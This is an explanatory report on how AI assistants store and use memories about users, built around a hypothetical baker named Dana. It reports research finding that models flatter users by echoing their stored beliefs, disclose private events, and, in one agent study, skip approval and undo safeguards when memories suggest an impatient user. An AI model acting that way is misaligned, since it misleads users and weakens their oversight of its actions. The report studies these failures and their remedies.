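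Woodward (2026) wrote in January, in *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence*, that Google's Gemini aims not to make "proactive assumptions" about sensitive data such as health, but will discuss it if the user asks. In October, OpenAI warned users that sensitive information they share can appear in ChatGPT's memory, and suggested an unpersonalized temporary chat for conversations they want to keep out of memory.

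Claude's default keeps Dana's medical details out of memory, but a rule from her bakery can still influence a medical answer. The default also prevents Claude from building up evidence about how she makes medical decisions, which could soon outweigh what it knows from the bakery. An assistant that stores business habits but not health decisions will keep relying on the less relevant evidence. Dana can fix this by turning on sensitive topics, but then her health information will be stored in memory.

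Turning memory off isn't always a reset either.

- **Claude (November 2026).** Pausing keeps the existing memories but stops Claude from using them or adding new ones. Resetting permanently deletes all of them, including project memories. Deleting a conversation does not delete the memories Claude made from it.
- **ChatGPT (October 2026).** Turning Memory off leaves past chats in place, and ChatGPT may build new memories from them if the user turns it on again. To remove a saved memory completely, the user has to delete it, the chat it came from and any other source that contains it.
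- **Gemini (March 2026).** To remove something Gemini learned from a connected app, the user has to delete every chat that mentions it and disconnect the app. After only one of these steps, Gemini might still find the information.

Users need to find a remembered detail before they can delete it. In *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary*, Keverenge (2026) reported on 10 November that Gemini had begun sorting remembered details into background, relationships, work, interests and preferences. Users can edit or remove each detail and see a history of changes. Google officially limited the feature to paying adults in the United States, though Keverenge found it working in a browser on a free account elsewhere. The categories make mistakes easier to spot, but Keverenge describes no way to confine a work memory to questions about work.

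### Four designs and what they cost Dana

Suppose Dana spends the morning on a bakery's accounts, then asks her assistant whether to have a growth removed. The assistant's answer depends partly on where its designer set the boundary between carrying over what it has learned about her and starting afresh.

With **one shared model**, the assistant already knows that Dana is vegetarian, that nobody else can run the ovens and that December is her busiest month. It could ask who will cover for her while she recovers, which she may not have considered. But the same store also holds her scorn for forecasts and her preference for trials, which could skew its advice. Google's own list of faults in *Building Personal Intelligence* (Venkatachary, 2026) includes "tunnel vision", where Gemini might fill a trip to Australia with coffee shops because the user likes them, or centre its answers on the user's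 job because of one email. For Dana, the equivalent would be advice about surgery that treats the bakery's Christmas sales as the main consideration. Similarly, if she later asked about renewing the shop's lease, the assistant might bring up her diagnosis when she only wanted to compare rents.

**Walled compartments** prevent both problems. A separate health project would contain no bakery rules, and Dana's diagnosis would stay out of the lease question. But she would have to explain her circumstances again, at a time when she is worried and may leave things out, and the assistant would have no reason to ask about the ovens. Some questions also need information from both projects, such as whether the business can afford six weeks of replacement staff. She would have to copy the accounts into the health project or her recovery time into the bakery one.

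If the bakery project is shared, the second choice has a further drawback. OpenAI's *Projects in ChatGPT* explains that ChatGPT can draw on any chat in a shared project when it answers the group. An employee who asked about January's rota might therefore learn why Dana will be away.

A **shared core with local additions** would make her basic facts available everywhere and keep her rules of judgement in the domain where she showed them. The assistant would know about the ovens and her diet when she asked about the growth, but would not apply her rule about trials. The main drawback is that someone has to decide what belongs in the core, and a mistake there affects every domain. For example, Cahyono found that "wants short answers", which seems an obvious candidate, made models leave out critical information.

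Claude's November design resembles this one, but it sorts memories by where the conversation took place rather than by the kind of information they contain. If Dana never set up a bakery project, everything she said about forecasts would be in the part of memory that Claude can use everywhere.

Letting **the user choose each time** gives Dana the most control. She could ask her medical question with memory off, then ask it again with memory on and compare the answers. But she has to know that the notes might mislead her, remember the setting and use it early enough. People probably won't do this often, since few of the ChatGPT memories that Dash and colleagues examined followed a request to save something. Being asked before every conversation would also become tiresome, and she might soon click "yes" without thinking.

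The shared core seems the best default for Dana if the designer sorts information by kind. She still has the same diet and no other baker when she changes the subject, but the tests in HugAgent suggest that what an assistant learns about how a person reasons carries over much less. The assistant could still offer her a choice when she asks a serious question in a new domain. She can answer "Should I take your business commitments into account?", and that question is more useful than a general switch for memory.

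### Taking a user model to another company

Dana would also start afresh if she changed assistants, unless she could take her user model with her. In *Make the switch*, published on 26 March, Sanglaji (2026) announced two ways to bring a user model to Gemini. Google's *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps* (copy from 30 April) gives the steps.

1. **Import a summary.** Gemini supplies a prompt, which the user pastes into the old assistant. The old assistant writes down what it remembers, and the user pastes its reply into Gemini.
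2. **Import the chats.** The user downloads their history from the old service and uploads it as a compressed file of up to 5 gigabytes. Google keeps the imported chats with the user's other activity and uses that data to improve its services, including by training models.

The April page excluded the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, but a copy of Google's *Gemini launches new personalisation features in the UK* from the same month described the tools as available in the UK. In November 2026, Anthropic also had an import and export feature that it called experimental.

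Sanglaji lists interests, a sibling's name and where someone grew up as examples of what a summary carries. Engadget's *Google Gemini now lets you import your chats and data* adds the person's usual writing style. These are fairly safe to move because the user can tell at a glance whether they are right.

Inferences are riskier to carry over than what the user said. In *A Durable Synthesis of You*, Gaertner (2026) examines the mock-up in Google's announcement, in which the pasted text is titled "User Onboarding Memory Log". He objects that such a log contains "less what you said than what a system decided you meant", and that the system assembled it from passing remarks over months of chats. The new company then receives a finished description that the user never wrote.

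Woodward's post describes how Gemini might see hundreds of photos of someone at a golf course and conclude that they love golf, when they go because they love their son. While the assistant can see the photos, it might notice that the son is in all of them. The next assistant can't check this if it receives only the summary "loves golf". Similarly, it could receive "Dana thinks professional forecasts are worthless" with no mention of the consultant, the date or the bakery. ChatGPT can sometimes show which past chat contributed to an answer, but a copied sentence has no such link.

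This objection is strongest when someone imports only the summary. Moving the chat history too is better because it contains much of the evidence, though nothing in Google's instructions connects a statement in the summary to a passage in the history. Dana can also edit the summary before she pastes it, and adding "about bakery sales" to the line on forecasts would take a few seconds, provided she realizes it matters.

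Global Memory Workshop's *The Future of Personal AI* (2026), the report of a meeting at Stanford in March, proposes a more thorough solution, in which users control one memory store that many assistants can consult, instead of each company keeping its own. When an assistant requests information, separate software would check what the user has allowed and release only what the task needs. The store would record the source, date and confidence of each entry, keep the user's statements apart from a model's inferences, and log every access. The user could withdraw permission at any time.

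The workshop argues, partly on economic grounds, that as good models become common, knowledge of the user becomes the scarce resource, so companies have a reason to make it hard to take away. That is plausible, although Google's import tool shows that a company trying to attract users has a reason to make this knowledge easy to transfer. The report also acknowledges that earlier personal data stores struggled because people had to run them themselves and few applications supported them.

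Its two examples make the job look easier than it is. A pupil called Alice moves her maths results from one learning program to another, and a boy called Ethan takes his vaccination record to a new clinic. In both cases the information stays in its original domain and keeps its meaning. A medical assistant with permission to read Dana's entry on trials still wouldn't know whether the rule makes sense for surgery. The report leaves open whether permission should apply by domain, purpose, role or session, which is the hardest part of the design for a general assistant.

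### What European law requires

Under Article 5 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), adopted in 2016, companies must collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and may not process it further in a way that is incompatible with those purposes. Unless the person consents to a new purpose or a law provides for it, Article 6(4) requires the company to consider the link between the old and new purposes, the context of collection, the nature of the data, the possible consequences for the person, and any safeguards.

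These are sensible questions about Dana's bakery notes, but the law may not require anyone to ask them. If a company collected the notes to run the bakery project, using them in medical advice looks like a new purpose. If it collected them to personalize an assistant for everything, it can argue that the purpose hasn't changed. But a very broad purpose carries its own legal risk. In 2013, Europe's data protection authorities, interpreting similar wording in the previous law, wrote that a vague purpose such as "improving users' experience" would usually not be specific enough.

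Article 9 prohibits processing information about health or political opinions unless an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent. This matters most when an assistant might carry Dana's diagnosis into her business conversations. Her habit of testing new loaves is ordinary personal data, even when an assistant uses it to answer a medical question.

Article 16 gives people the right to have inaccurate data corrected and incomplete data completed, taking into account the purpose of the processing. In *Nowak* (2017), a case about an examiner's comments, the EU's Court of Justice held that opinions about a person can be personal data and that their accuracy depends on why they were collected. On that reasoning, "thinks professional forecasts are worthless" might be accurate for planning bakery sales but incomplete in a memory store that is also used to answer medical questions.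 Dana would then have a good argument for adding that the note applies only to sales forecasts.

The right to move data is narrower than the right to correct it. Article 20 covers data that a person has "provided" to a company, and regulators' guidance excludes what the company inferred from it. Dana could therefore demand her messages but not necessarily the conclusions an assistant drew from them, although she can ask to see those under the right of access. By contrast, the quickest option in Google's import tool moves the conclusions but not the messages. The Stanford report argues that data rights in Europe and California point towards memory that users control, but that the technology to make those rights meaningful doesn't yet exist at scale.

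The Digital Markets Act, adopted in 2022, sets boundaries between services. It applies to companies that the European Commission has designated as gatekeepers, which have included Google's parent company, Alphabet, since 2023. With narrow exceptions, Article 5(2) forbids gatekeepers from combining personal data from a designated service, such as Search or YouTube, with data from their other services unless the user has been given a specific choice and has consented. If the user refuses, the company may not ask again for the same purpose for a year.

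An assistant that builds its user model from someone's searches, videos and email would need to follow that rule. The Act has much less effect within a single chat service. If Dana discusses both her accounts and her operation there, the Act doesn't stop the assistant from carrying a habit from one conversation to the other.

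## Choosing which memories may shape an answer

A project or an incognito chat limits which memories reach the model, but the assistant still has to determine which of those memories matter to a particular question. Many assistants put the user's notes in the prompt together and let the model choose among them. Several research groups have measured how often models choose badly and have tried to improve their choices.

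### Two ways a memory can spoil an answer

*Cross-domain leakage* occurs when a stored item from one domain shapes an answer in another domain where it is irrelevant. Suppose Dana asks how much to pay into a pension, and the assistant tells her to start with a token amount and see how the first year goes. The assistant has applied her rule about running cheap trials at her bakery, which has no bearing on how much money she will need at 70.

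An assistant shows *memory-induced sycophancy* when it agrees with the user's stored beliefs on a question that calls for an objective answer. Suppose Dana asks how reliable the survival figures in her doctor's letter are. The answer depends partly on how many patients researchers followed and how similar those patients were to her. If the assistant replies that such figures are mostly guesswork, it is repeating her own opinion of forecasters, and she may mistake this for independent confirmation.

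That reply also involves leakage, because her opinion came from the bakery. But sycophancy can also happen within a single domain. If Dana asks whether a professional forecast of December sales would beat her own guess, her opinion of forecasters is on topic but doesn't settle the question. Keeping domains apart can therefore prevent leakage without doing much to reduce sycophancy.

### How models do on deliberately hard cases

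*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 500 invented cases. Each case pairs a question with 4 to 16 memories about the person asking it. Two hundred cases test for leakage by including memories from other domains that the answer doesn't need. Another 200 test for sycophancy by asking a neutral question when the memories include the person's belief on the subject. The last 100 check whether the model uses a memory that the answer does need, since a model could otherwise pass by ignoring all the memories.

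The models saw the whole list in the system prompt. A judging model then rated each leakage and sycophancy answer from 1 to 5 for how badly the memories had distorted it, and 3 or more counted as a failure. The table gives the median and the results for five of the models.

| Model | Leakage failures | Sycophancy failures | Failures to use a needed memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4% | 59% | 23% |
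| GPT-4o | 13% | 88% | 53% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18% | 87.5% | 2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 59.5% | 100% | 4% |
| Qwen3-235B (reasoning version) | 91% | 100% | 12% |
| Median of all 18 | 53% | 97.8% | 16.5% |

GPT-5.2 had the lowest rates of leakage and sycophancy, and the Qwen model had the highest rate of leakage. All 18 models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

The researchers searched for difficult cases, so these are not everyday failure rates. A language model wrote possible cases, and a search program repeatedly varied the ones that most reliably made three other models fail. The researchers then tested the best candidates on three more models, and people reviewed every remaining case for realism.

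The scoring raises the rates too. Each model answered every leakage and sycophancy case three times, and one bad answer was enough to fail the case. If every case were equally hard and a single answer went wrong with probability *q*, the median model's leakage rate would mean:

*1 − (1 − q)³ = 0.53, so q ≈ 0.22*

Some cases are harder than others, so the true rate for a single answer is between 22% and 53%. The same calculation for sycophancy gives between 72% and 98%. Even the lower figures are high, but they apply only when the memory store contains a tempting memory. Dana's store contains one for her question about surgery, but not for her question about removing a wine stain.

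Pulipaka and colleagues swapped memories at random between cases to check that the memories were causing the leakage. Failure rates fell to between a half and a twelfth of their original levels. Removing the memories also greatly reduced sycophancy but didn't eliminate it, because models agree with people too readily even without them.

In the leakage cases, models failed about 53% of the time when a question repeated a phrase from a memory, and about 47% of the time when the two shared only a broad theme. If Dana asks whether she should join a clinical trial, the word "trial" alone could lead the assistant to bring up her rule about testing bread. Among combinations of domains, the failure rate was highest, at 61%, for health questions paired with memories about education and formative experiences.

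GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Pro were good at using memories but bad at ignoring them when they should, whereas Claude Opus 4.5 almost always used the memories it needed and still leaked much less than most models. Across the 18 models, failing to use a needed memory had a correlation of −0.38 with leakage and −0.25 with sycophancy. Models with better recall therefore tended to do slightly worse on the other two tests, but with so few models, correlations this weak could easily be due to chance. A designer can't assume that a model with a high recall score will also ignore memories when it should, but doesn't have to accept more leakage to get better recall.

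### Why models use memories they don't need

In *OP-Bench*, Hu, Long and colleagues (2026) looked for the causes. They wrote 1,700 questions about 20 people whose long conversations were already available to researchers, then compared models with and without memory. The questions tested for irrelevant personal remarks, sycophancy and repetition (bringing the same few facts into every answer). Adding memory lowered the average score by 26% to 61%, depending on the model and the memory system.

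Part of that drop was unavoidable. Models without memory can't misuse it, so they scored almost 100 out of 100 on the questions that needed nothing personal. The questions containing a false statement allow a fairer comparison, because a model can wrongly accept the statement with or without memory. GPT-4o-mini scored 81 on these without memory and between 38 and 44 with it.

Hu and colleagues identify three causes.

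- **The search nearly always returns something.** When a question had nothing to do with the person's past conversations, the memory systems still supplied a substantial number of entries, most of them only slightly similar to the question.
- **The model gives memories too much weight.** Attention is a measure of how strongly a model draws on each part of its input as it writes. For the same length of text, models paid more than twice as much attention to the memories as to the question. Attention is only a rough guide to what causes an answer, but this fits the other results.
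- **A similar memory can still be the wrong one.** Some questions resembled the person's interests without being about the person. The search returned close matches, and the models used them when they should not have.

A question about someone else can easily cause the third problem. If Dana asks how a friend should open a café, the assistant might recommend cheap trials because Dana likes them, although the friend may have a different budget and a lease to sign by Friday. PersistBench includes cases that test whether models wrongly apply the user's traits to another person, and models failed about 45% of them.

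More elaborate memory systems made the problem worse. GPT-4o-mini averaged 56 with a plain search of past conversations but between 40 and 46 with systems that extract facts or build a profile. One possible reason is that a profile drops the circumstances behind a statement, as the one-line version of Dana's rule does.

### A profile can make a model more agreeable about everything

The PersistBench cases contain a belief about the subject of the question. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) found in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* that information about a user can also make a model more agreeable on subjects the user has never discussed with it. In their study, 38 students used a chatbot for two weeks and exchanged an average of 90 messages each. Five models then gave advice on ten personal conflicts adapted from a Reddit forum, whose users had judged the person asking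 to be in the wrong in all ten.

An answer counted as sycophantic if it didn't hint that the person had done something wrong. GPT-4o made these judgements and agreed with the majority of three human judges 81.5% of the time. The researchers compared answers written with no background, with the student's full conversations, and with a short profile that a model had extracted from those conversations.

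| Model | Sycophantic answers with no background | Change with full conversations | Change with a memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | No significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

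For three of the five models, a short profile had a much larger effect than the conversations it came from. But only the profile came with an instruction to personalize the answer, and Jain and colleagues think this instruction may have mattered more than the facts about the student. If so, designers have something easy to change, since they can rewrite the instruction. Prompt length may also contribute, because some models became more agreeable when given long conversations that had nothing to do with the student, by 15 points for Llama 4 Scout and 9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

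Jain and colleagues also had two of the models explain possible government policies on ten political topics, and asked the students how closely each explanation matched their views. Access to a student's conversations moved the explanations towards the student's views only when the model could infer those views. In those cases, the match rose by about a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale. A more accurate user model therefore makes this kind of slant more likely. An assistant with no information about Dana's politics would explain the ballot measure to her much as it would to anyone in town. After a year of conversations, its explanation might favour her side, and the slant might go unnoticed.

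### Knowing when to hold back

Newer models still have trouble leaving personal information out. *PersonaMem-v3* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes 200 artificial users created from more than a million anonymized actions on social media, with invented posts, conversations and calendars added. Three of its tests measure restraint in conversation. The model has to answer a general question without forcing in the user's tastes, help someone without bringing up a private event such as a divorce or an operation, and leave out personal details that the user has asked it not to use or that would be awkward.

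On general questions, the eight combinations of model and memory scored between 75% and 87%. Private events were harder, with scores from 38% for Gemini 3.5 Flash to 77% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. One example from the research is a hotel recommendation that mentions the user's past interest in facial surgery. Similarly, if Dana asks for a hotel in Lisbon soon after her operation, the assistant could favour places with a lift without needing to mention her scar.

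Jiang and colleagues then compared how models performed when they read the user's whole history and when they read a short memory they had written themselves. GPT-5.5's average over the three tests fell from 75.4% with the whole history to 71.0% with the written memory, while Gemini 3.5 Flash's rose from 57.0% to 69.9%. On the private-event test, Gemini revealed private information in 36.6% of its answers with the whole history and 6.5% with the written memory.

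When the researchers exchanged the two models' notes, GPT-5.5 did worse with Gemini's and Gemini did better with GPT-5.5's, so Gemini's improvement didn't come from having more discreet notes. GPT-5.5 seems more inclined than Gemini to treat anything in a tidy profile as safe to mention. A designer who changes the model behind an assistant should therefore test its restraint again, even if the memory store stays the same.

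### When a memory changes an action

Memories can also influence the settings an agent chooses during a task. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond Similarity* with six models and four memory systems, including OpenClaw, a personal agent that people run on their own computers. In 105 tasks, the agent had to choose safety settings, such as whether to check its work, keep a log, ask for approval or make the change easy to undo. The memories described everyday traits such as impatience.

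Without memory, the models chose badly in about 39% of tasks on average. With memory, this rose to between 61% and 76%, depending on the memory system. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose badly least often without memory, in 23% of tasks, but did so in 77% to 91% of tasks with memory. An agent that updates prices on the bakery's website might likewise infer from "wants short answers" that Dana has no patience for a preview, and publish a loaf at 40 cents instead of 4 euros.

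Zhang and colleagues also ran PersistBench's sycophancy cases on the same systems. The average failure rate was 19.3% without memory and roughly 37.5% to 44.9% with it. These rates are much lower than in the original test. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, failed every sycophancy case in the original test but only 36% to 44% in this one. In Zhang and colleagues' test, the memory systems searched for relevant entries instead of listing them all, and GPT-4o-mini judged the answers. With differences this large, comparing rates within a study is safer than comparing them between studies.

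### Filtering and sorting memories

The simplest remedy is to keep irrelevant memories away from the model. Software can turn a question and a memory into *embeddings*, lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and calculate their similarity. It then gives the model only the memories whose similarity exceeds a chosen threshold. When Pulipaka and colleagues raised the threshold from 0 to 60%, leakage fell from 50% to 0 and sycophancy from 88% to 14%. But failures to use a needed memory rose from 20% to 97%, so the strictest setting was little different from having no memory.

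The similarity scores can also rank memories in the wrong order. If Dana asks about "trying" a treatment, her rule about trials might score higher than the note that nobody else can run the ovens, even though the note affects when she can have the treatment. Any threshold low enough to include the note would then also include the rule.

The table compares this with three more selective methods. The studies used different models and judges, so the rows are not directly comparable.

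| Remedy | Tested by | Leakage | Sycophancy | Failures to use a needed memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity threshold raised from 0 to 60% | Pulipaka and colleagues | 50% to 0 | 88% to 14% | 20% to 97% |
| Separate language model picks the memories | Pulipaka and colleagues | 50% to 31% | Almost no change | 19% to 27% |
| Memories grouped under domain headings | Hannoon and colleagues | 56% to 47% | 96.5% to about 95% | 23% to 21% |
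| MemGate, using GPT-4o-mini and OpenClaw | Zhang and colleagues | 27% to 3.5% | 33.5% to 31.5% | 14% to 7% |

*Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) kept every memory in the prompt and changed only the layout. A language model sorted the memories under headings such as health, finance and employment, and could add a heading when none of the standard eleven fitted. This lowered leakage in all seven models tested, by an average of 8.8 percentage points. The reduction was 5.7 points with only the eleven fixed headings, and 4.2 points when each heading was divided into smaller groups.

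An improvement of this size is worth having because the method takes so little work and loses nothing. It would also give Dana's notes their missing label by putting "prefers cheap, reversible trials" under a heading for the bakery. The method works less well for memories that belong in several domains, and the sorting model can put a note in the wrong one. The test lists contained at most 16 memories, so it is unclear how well the headings would work with several hundred.

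Zhang and colleagues built a more ambitious filter called MemGate, a small network of 9 million weights between the search and the main model.

1. **Search.** The ordinary search finds a few memories that resemble the question.
2. **Mask.** MemGate compares the question's embedding with each memory's and produces a set of numbers between 0 and 1, one for each number in the memory's embedding.
3. **Rescore.** It multiplies the memory's embedding by this mask, which weakens the features that don't suit the question, and calculates the similarity again.
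4. **Insert.** The software gives the main model the text of the memories with the highest new scores.

The same memory can therefore score well for one question and badly for another that uses similar words. Zhang and colleagues trained MemGate on 1,640 examples, each with a question, a memory that should influence the answer and one that should not. GPT-4o-mini wrote the examples, so the filter learned what a language model labels as appropriate rather than what any particular user would. MemGate added about a tenth of a second to each search in OpenClaw. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, it reduced failures in choosing safety settings to 26–29%, close to the rate without memory.

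Of these remedies, only the strict threshold did much to reduce sycophancy. A stored belief about the subject of a question is relevant by any ordinary standard, so a good filter lets it through. The problem is how the model then uses it.

Dana's opinion of forecasters could even improve an answer about her survival figures. Knowing that she is sceptical, the assistant could explain more carefully where the figures come from and how they differ from a consultant's guess about pastry sales. Her belief should affect how the assistant explains the evidence, but not what it concludes from it. Removing the memory would prevent the sycophancy but also lose the better explanation.

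Pulipaka and colleagues gave five models several sets of instructions on how to use memories. Telling a model to ignore memories unless they were strictly necessary reduced leakage and sycophancy, but it also reduced useful personalization. The best balance came from instructions that a program had repeatedly revised based on the models' mistakes. Under these instructions, the model had to separate directly relevant memories from those that were only background or irrelevant, and was never to treat the user's beliefs or preferences as facts.

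### Learning from what people prefer

Most of these tests rely on a language model to decide whether an answer used memory well. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a test in which 87 people judged the answers themselves. Each person provided notes about themselves and questions they had asked ChatGPT. For each question, a model wrote one answer with nine of the notes and one without any, and the person chose the answer they would rather receive.

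| Instruction to the model | Preferred the answer with memory | Preferred the answer without | No preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use memories only if they would clearly improve the answer | 43.3% | 40.6% | 16.1% |
| Use memories where relevant and appropriate | 38.7% | 41.9% | 19.4% |
| Use memories whenever possible | 34.6% | 49.3% | 16.2% |

The more the instruction encouraged personalization, the less people liked the answers. The researchers chose the questions where memory changed the answer most, so the figures don't describe ordinary conversations, where answers with and without memory might often be nearly the same. Preferences also differed by model. With the middle instruction, people preferred Claude Opus 5's answers with memory by 48% to 36%, but preferred Gemini 3.1 Pro's without it by 60% to 31%.

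Automatic judges chose the answer with memory much more often than people did. Where people had a strong preference, they chose it 45% of the time, while GPT-5.2 chose it 67% of the time and an existing reward model 81%. An assistant trained on scores from judges like these would probably learn to mention personal details more often than its users wanted.

The researchers therefore trained a reward model on the people's own choices. A language model read some of the comparisons and suggested what might explain them, which produced 12 features in one run, such as whether the memories were relevant and whether the answer assumed too much about the person. It then compared each pair of answers on every feature. Finally, a standard statistical method called logistic regression learned how much weight to give each one:

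*Probability of preferring the answer with memory = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−s))*

*s = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₂x₁₂*

Each *x* is the difference between the two answers on one feature, each *w* is the weight of that feature, and *b* is a general leaning towards or against memory. The reward model correctly predicted 72.8% of 291 strong preferences from people whose choices it had not learned from. Always choosing the answer without memory would have been right 55% of the time, and a language model that applied a list of similar criteria was right 59.6% of the time. When some participants repeated the task three days later, they chose the same side in 73.9% of the cases where they had first expressed a strong preference, so the reward model may have little room to improve.

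However, the two features with the largest weights were the number of headings and the length of the answer. With only the three memory features, the reward model was right 62.5% of the time. Nobody has yet trained an assistant with this reward model, and a company that did would have to make sure the assistant learned to use memory better and didn't just write longer answers.

This kind of training might also increase sycophancy. Dana could easily prefer the answer that calls her survival figures guesswork, particularly if the figures are bad. People's choices are good evidence of whether a personal remark was welcome, but much weaker evidence of whether a medical answer was right. Designers need a separate accuracy check for questions with an objective answer.

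### Learning what is worth storing

An assistant can also learn from which memories turn out to be useful. *Learning Personalized Memory Gating from Delayed One-Sided Feedback* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies this to the earlier decision of what to store when space is limited. The system counts a fact as useful if a later search finds it and a language model judges that it was necessary for the answer or substantially improved it.

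But the system gets this feedback only for the facts it keeps. If it discards a fact, there is no way to tell whether the fact would have helped. Computer scientists call this problem *apple tasting*, because a shopper can't tell whether an apple is good without buying it. To deal with this, Ji and colleagues' system tends to store facts whose usefulness is uncertain. It starts with patterns learned from other users and adjusts them as this user's needs become clearer.

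They tested it on 20 artificial users with long histories. When the store had room for 500 facts, it still held a needed fact 56.1% of the time, compared with 50.8% for a system that stored everything and dropped the oldest facts when full. The gain ranged from 2.5 to 5.4 percentage points across store sizes. A system that knew in advance which facts would be needed would have reached 97.5% with room for 500, so most of the problem remains.

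This method can't determine whether a memory should shape a particular answer. Dana's rule about trials helps at the bakery almost every week, so the system would rightly keep it, and it would then be available when she asks about surgery. A designer could adapt the method by recording a memory's usefulness separately for each domain. The rule would then have a strong record for new loaves and none for medicine, which the assistant could consider before using it.

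### Use, ignore or ask

An assistant that has found a possibly relevant memory can use it, ignore it or ask the user about it. The best choice depends on how likely the memory is to be relevant, how much it would help if it is, and how much harm it would do if it isn't. Suppose the probability that it is relevant is 0.3, the benefit is 1 and the harm is 0.5. If ignoring the memory counts as 0, using it is worth:

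*0.3 × 1 − 0.7 × 0.5 = −0.05*

So the assistant should not use the memory without checking. Now suppose it can ask a short question, which costs 0.1 because it takes up some of the user's time and patience. If the user answers correctly, the assistant gets the benefit when the memory is relevant and avoids the harm when it isn't:

*0.3 × 1 − 0.1 = 0.2*

Asking is the best of the three choices here. With the same benefit, harm and cost, the assistant should ignore the memory if the probability is below 0.1, ask if it is between 0.1 and 0.8, and use the memory without asking if it is above 0.8. If it has no chance to ask, it should use the memory only when the probability is above:

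*harm ÷ (benefit + harm) = 0.5 ÷ 1.5 ≈ 0.33*

Ji and colleagues derive a rule of the same form for storing facts, with an extra term for the cost of missing something important. Adding that term here lowers the threshold:

*harm ÷ (benefit + harm + cost of missing it)*

If Dana were allergic to penicillin, failing to mention it could be very dangerous. If we scored that harm at 10, the threshold would fall to about 0.04, so the assistant should bring up the allergy even when it probably doesn't matter.

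The next table applies the rule to three of Dana's questions. The numbers are invented, and the cost of asking is 0.1 each time.

| Memory and question | Probability it is relevant | Benefit | Harm | Value of using it | Value of asking | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vegetarian; where to eat in Lisbon | 0.95 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.93 | 0.85 | Use |
| Prefers trials; which of two hay fever tablets to take | 0.6 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | Ask |
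| Prefers trials; whether to delay removing a growth | 0.05 | 1 | 10 | −9.45 | −0.05 | Ignore |

The calculation assumes that the user knows the right answer, which is often true of facts and tastes but less often of heuristics. Suppose Dana is right only 80% of the time about whether her rule fits. In the first example, asking would then be worth:

*0.3 × 0.8 × 1 − 0.7 × 0.2 × 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.07*

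This is still slightly better than ignoring the memory. But if the harm were 5 instead of 0.5, asking would be worth −0.56, because one time in five Dana would approve a rule that didn't fit. When a mistake would be serious, the assistant can ask her about something she knows or can find out, such as whether her doctor has said what could happen if she waits three months, but it shouldn't ask whether she would like to apply her usual approach.

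The probability is the hardest number to estimate. A model's own estimate may be poor, as the General User Model's confidence scores were. A designer could start with high values for facts and low values for heuristics from other domains, then adjust both as evidence comes in. The reward model's results suggest that imperfect estimates can still be useful. The model was right 88.8% of the time on the quarter of comparisons where it was most confident, so an assistant with a similar predictor could act on its confident predictions and ask the user about some of the others.

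Asking also lets the assistant learn whether a memory applies, an advantage the calculation leaves out. The assistant can then store the answer as part of the memory's scope. If it ignores the memory instead, it learns nothing about whether the memory would have helped, just as Ji and colleagues' system learns nothing from a fact it discards. If Dana's reply about the hay fever tablets also settles four later questions about medicines she can safely stop taking, the penalty for asking falls from 0.1 to 0.02 for each of the five. The assistant should store her reply as applying only to medicines she can safely stop. Otherwise it might later take the note to mean that Dana likes to experiment with her health in general.

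## Revising what the assistant believes about its user

Sooner or later, a user does something that contradicts the user model. Suppose Dana follows her doctor's advice about the growth and books the first date the hospital offers, without asking about alternatives. This conflicts with her stored preference for cheap, reversible trials. How the assistant should handle that preference depends on why her choice conflicts with it.

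### Four reasons for a conflict

The item may have been wrong from the start, Dana may have changed, the item may hold only in some domains, or she may have made an exception. Each possibility calls for a different correction, and the wrong correction causes new problems.

| Why the evidence conflicts | Example | Repair | What a wrong repair does |
|---|---|---|---|
| The item was always wrong | An employee borrowed Dana's tablet to ask about living with coeliac disease, and the assistant stored that Dana has it | Delete the item and everything inferred from it | If the assistant records a change, it will believe she once had the disease |
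| Dana has changed | A new accountant's forecasts prove right two years running, and she starts to rely on them | Mark the old item as past and add the new one | If the assistant deletes the old item as an error, it can't explain her earlier decisions |
| The item holds only in some domains | She tests new loaves cheaply but settles medical matters at once | Keep the item and narrow its scope | If the assistant records a change, it will recommend large commitments at the bakery |
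| Dana made an exception | She signs a ten-year lease because the landlord would otherwise sell the building | Keep the item and store the case with its reason | If the assistant rewrites the item, one unusual week will outweigh a year of evidence |

On its own, the hospital booking fits every explanation but the first, and even the first is possible if the assistant misread Dana's remarks about bread. Her other decisions from around the same time can help. If she is still running small tests on her loaves in the month she books the operation, she probably hasn't changed in general. If her last ten decisions of every kind have been large commitments, she probably has. An exception often has a reason that is unlikely to recur, such as the landlord's plan to sell. If the evidence doesn't settle the question, the assistant can ask Dana whether she wants to handle other medical decisions the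 same way.

### What the theory of belief revision offers

Logicians and computer scientists have long studied how to revise beliefs. The standard theory, known as AGM, comes from a 1985 paper by Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) explains that AGM represents a person's beliefs as a set of sentences and defines three ways to change that set.

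- **Expansion** adds a sentence and removes nothing.
- **Contraction** removes a sentence, along with enough others that the remaining ones no longer imply it.
- **Revision** adds a sentence and removes whatever contradicts it.

Revision combines the other two. If *K* is the set of beliefs and *p* is the new sentence, the formula is:

*K ∗ p = (K ÷ ¬p) + p*

To accept *p*, the assistant first removes enough beliefs that the rest no longer imply the opposite of *p*, then adds *p*. It should give up as little as possible, starting with the least useful beliefs.

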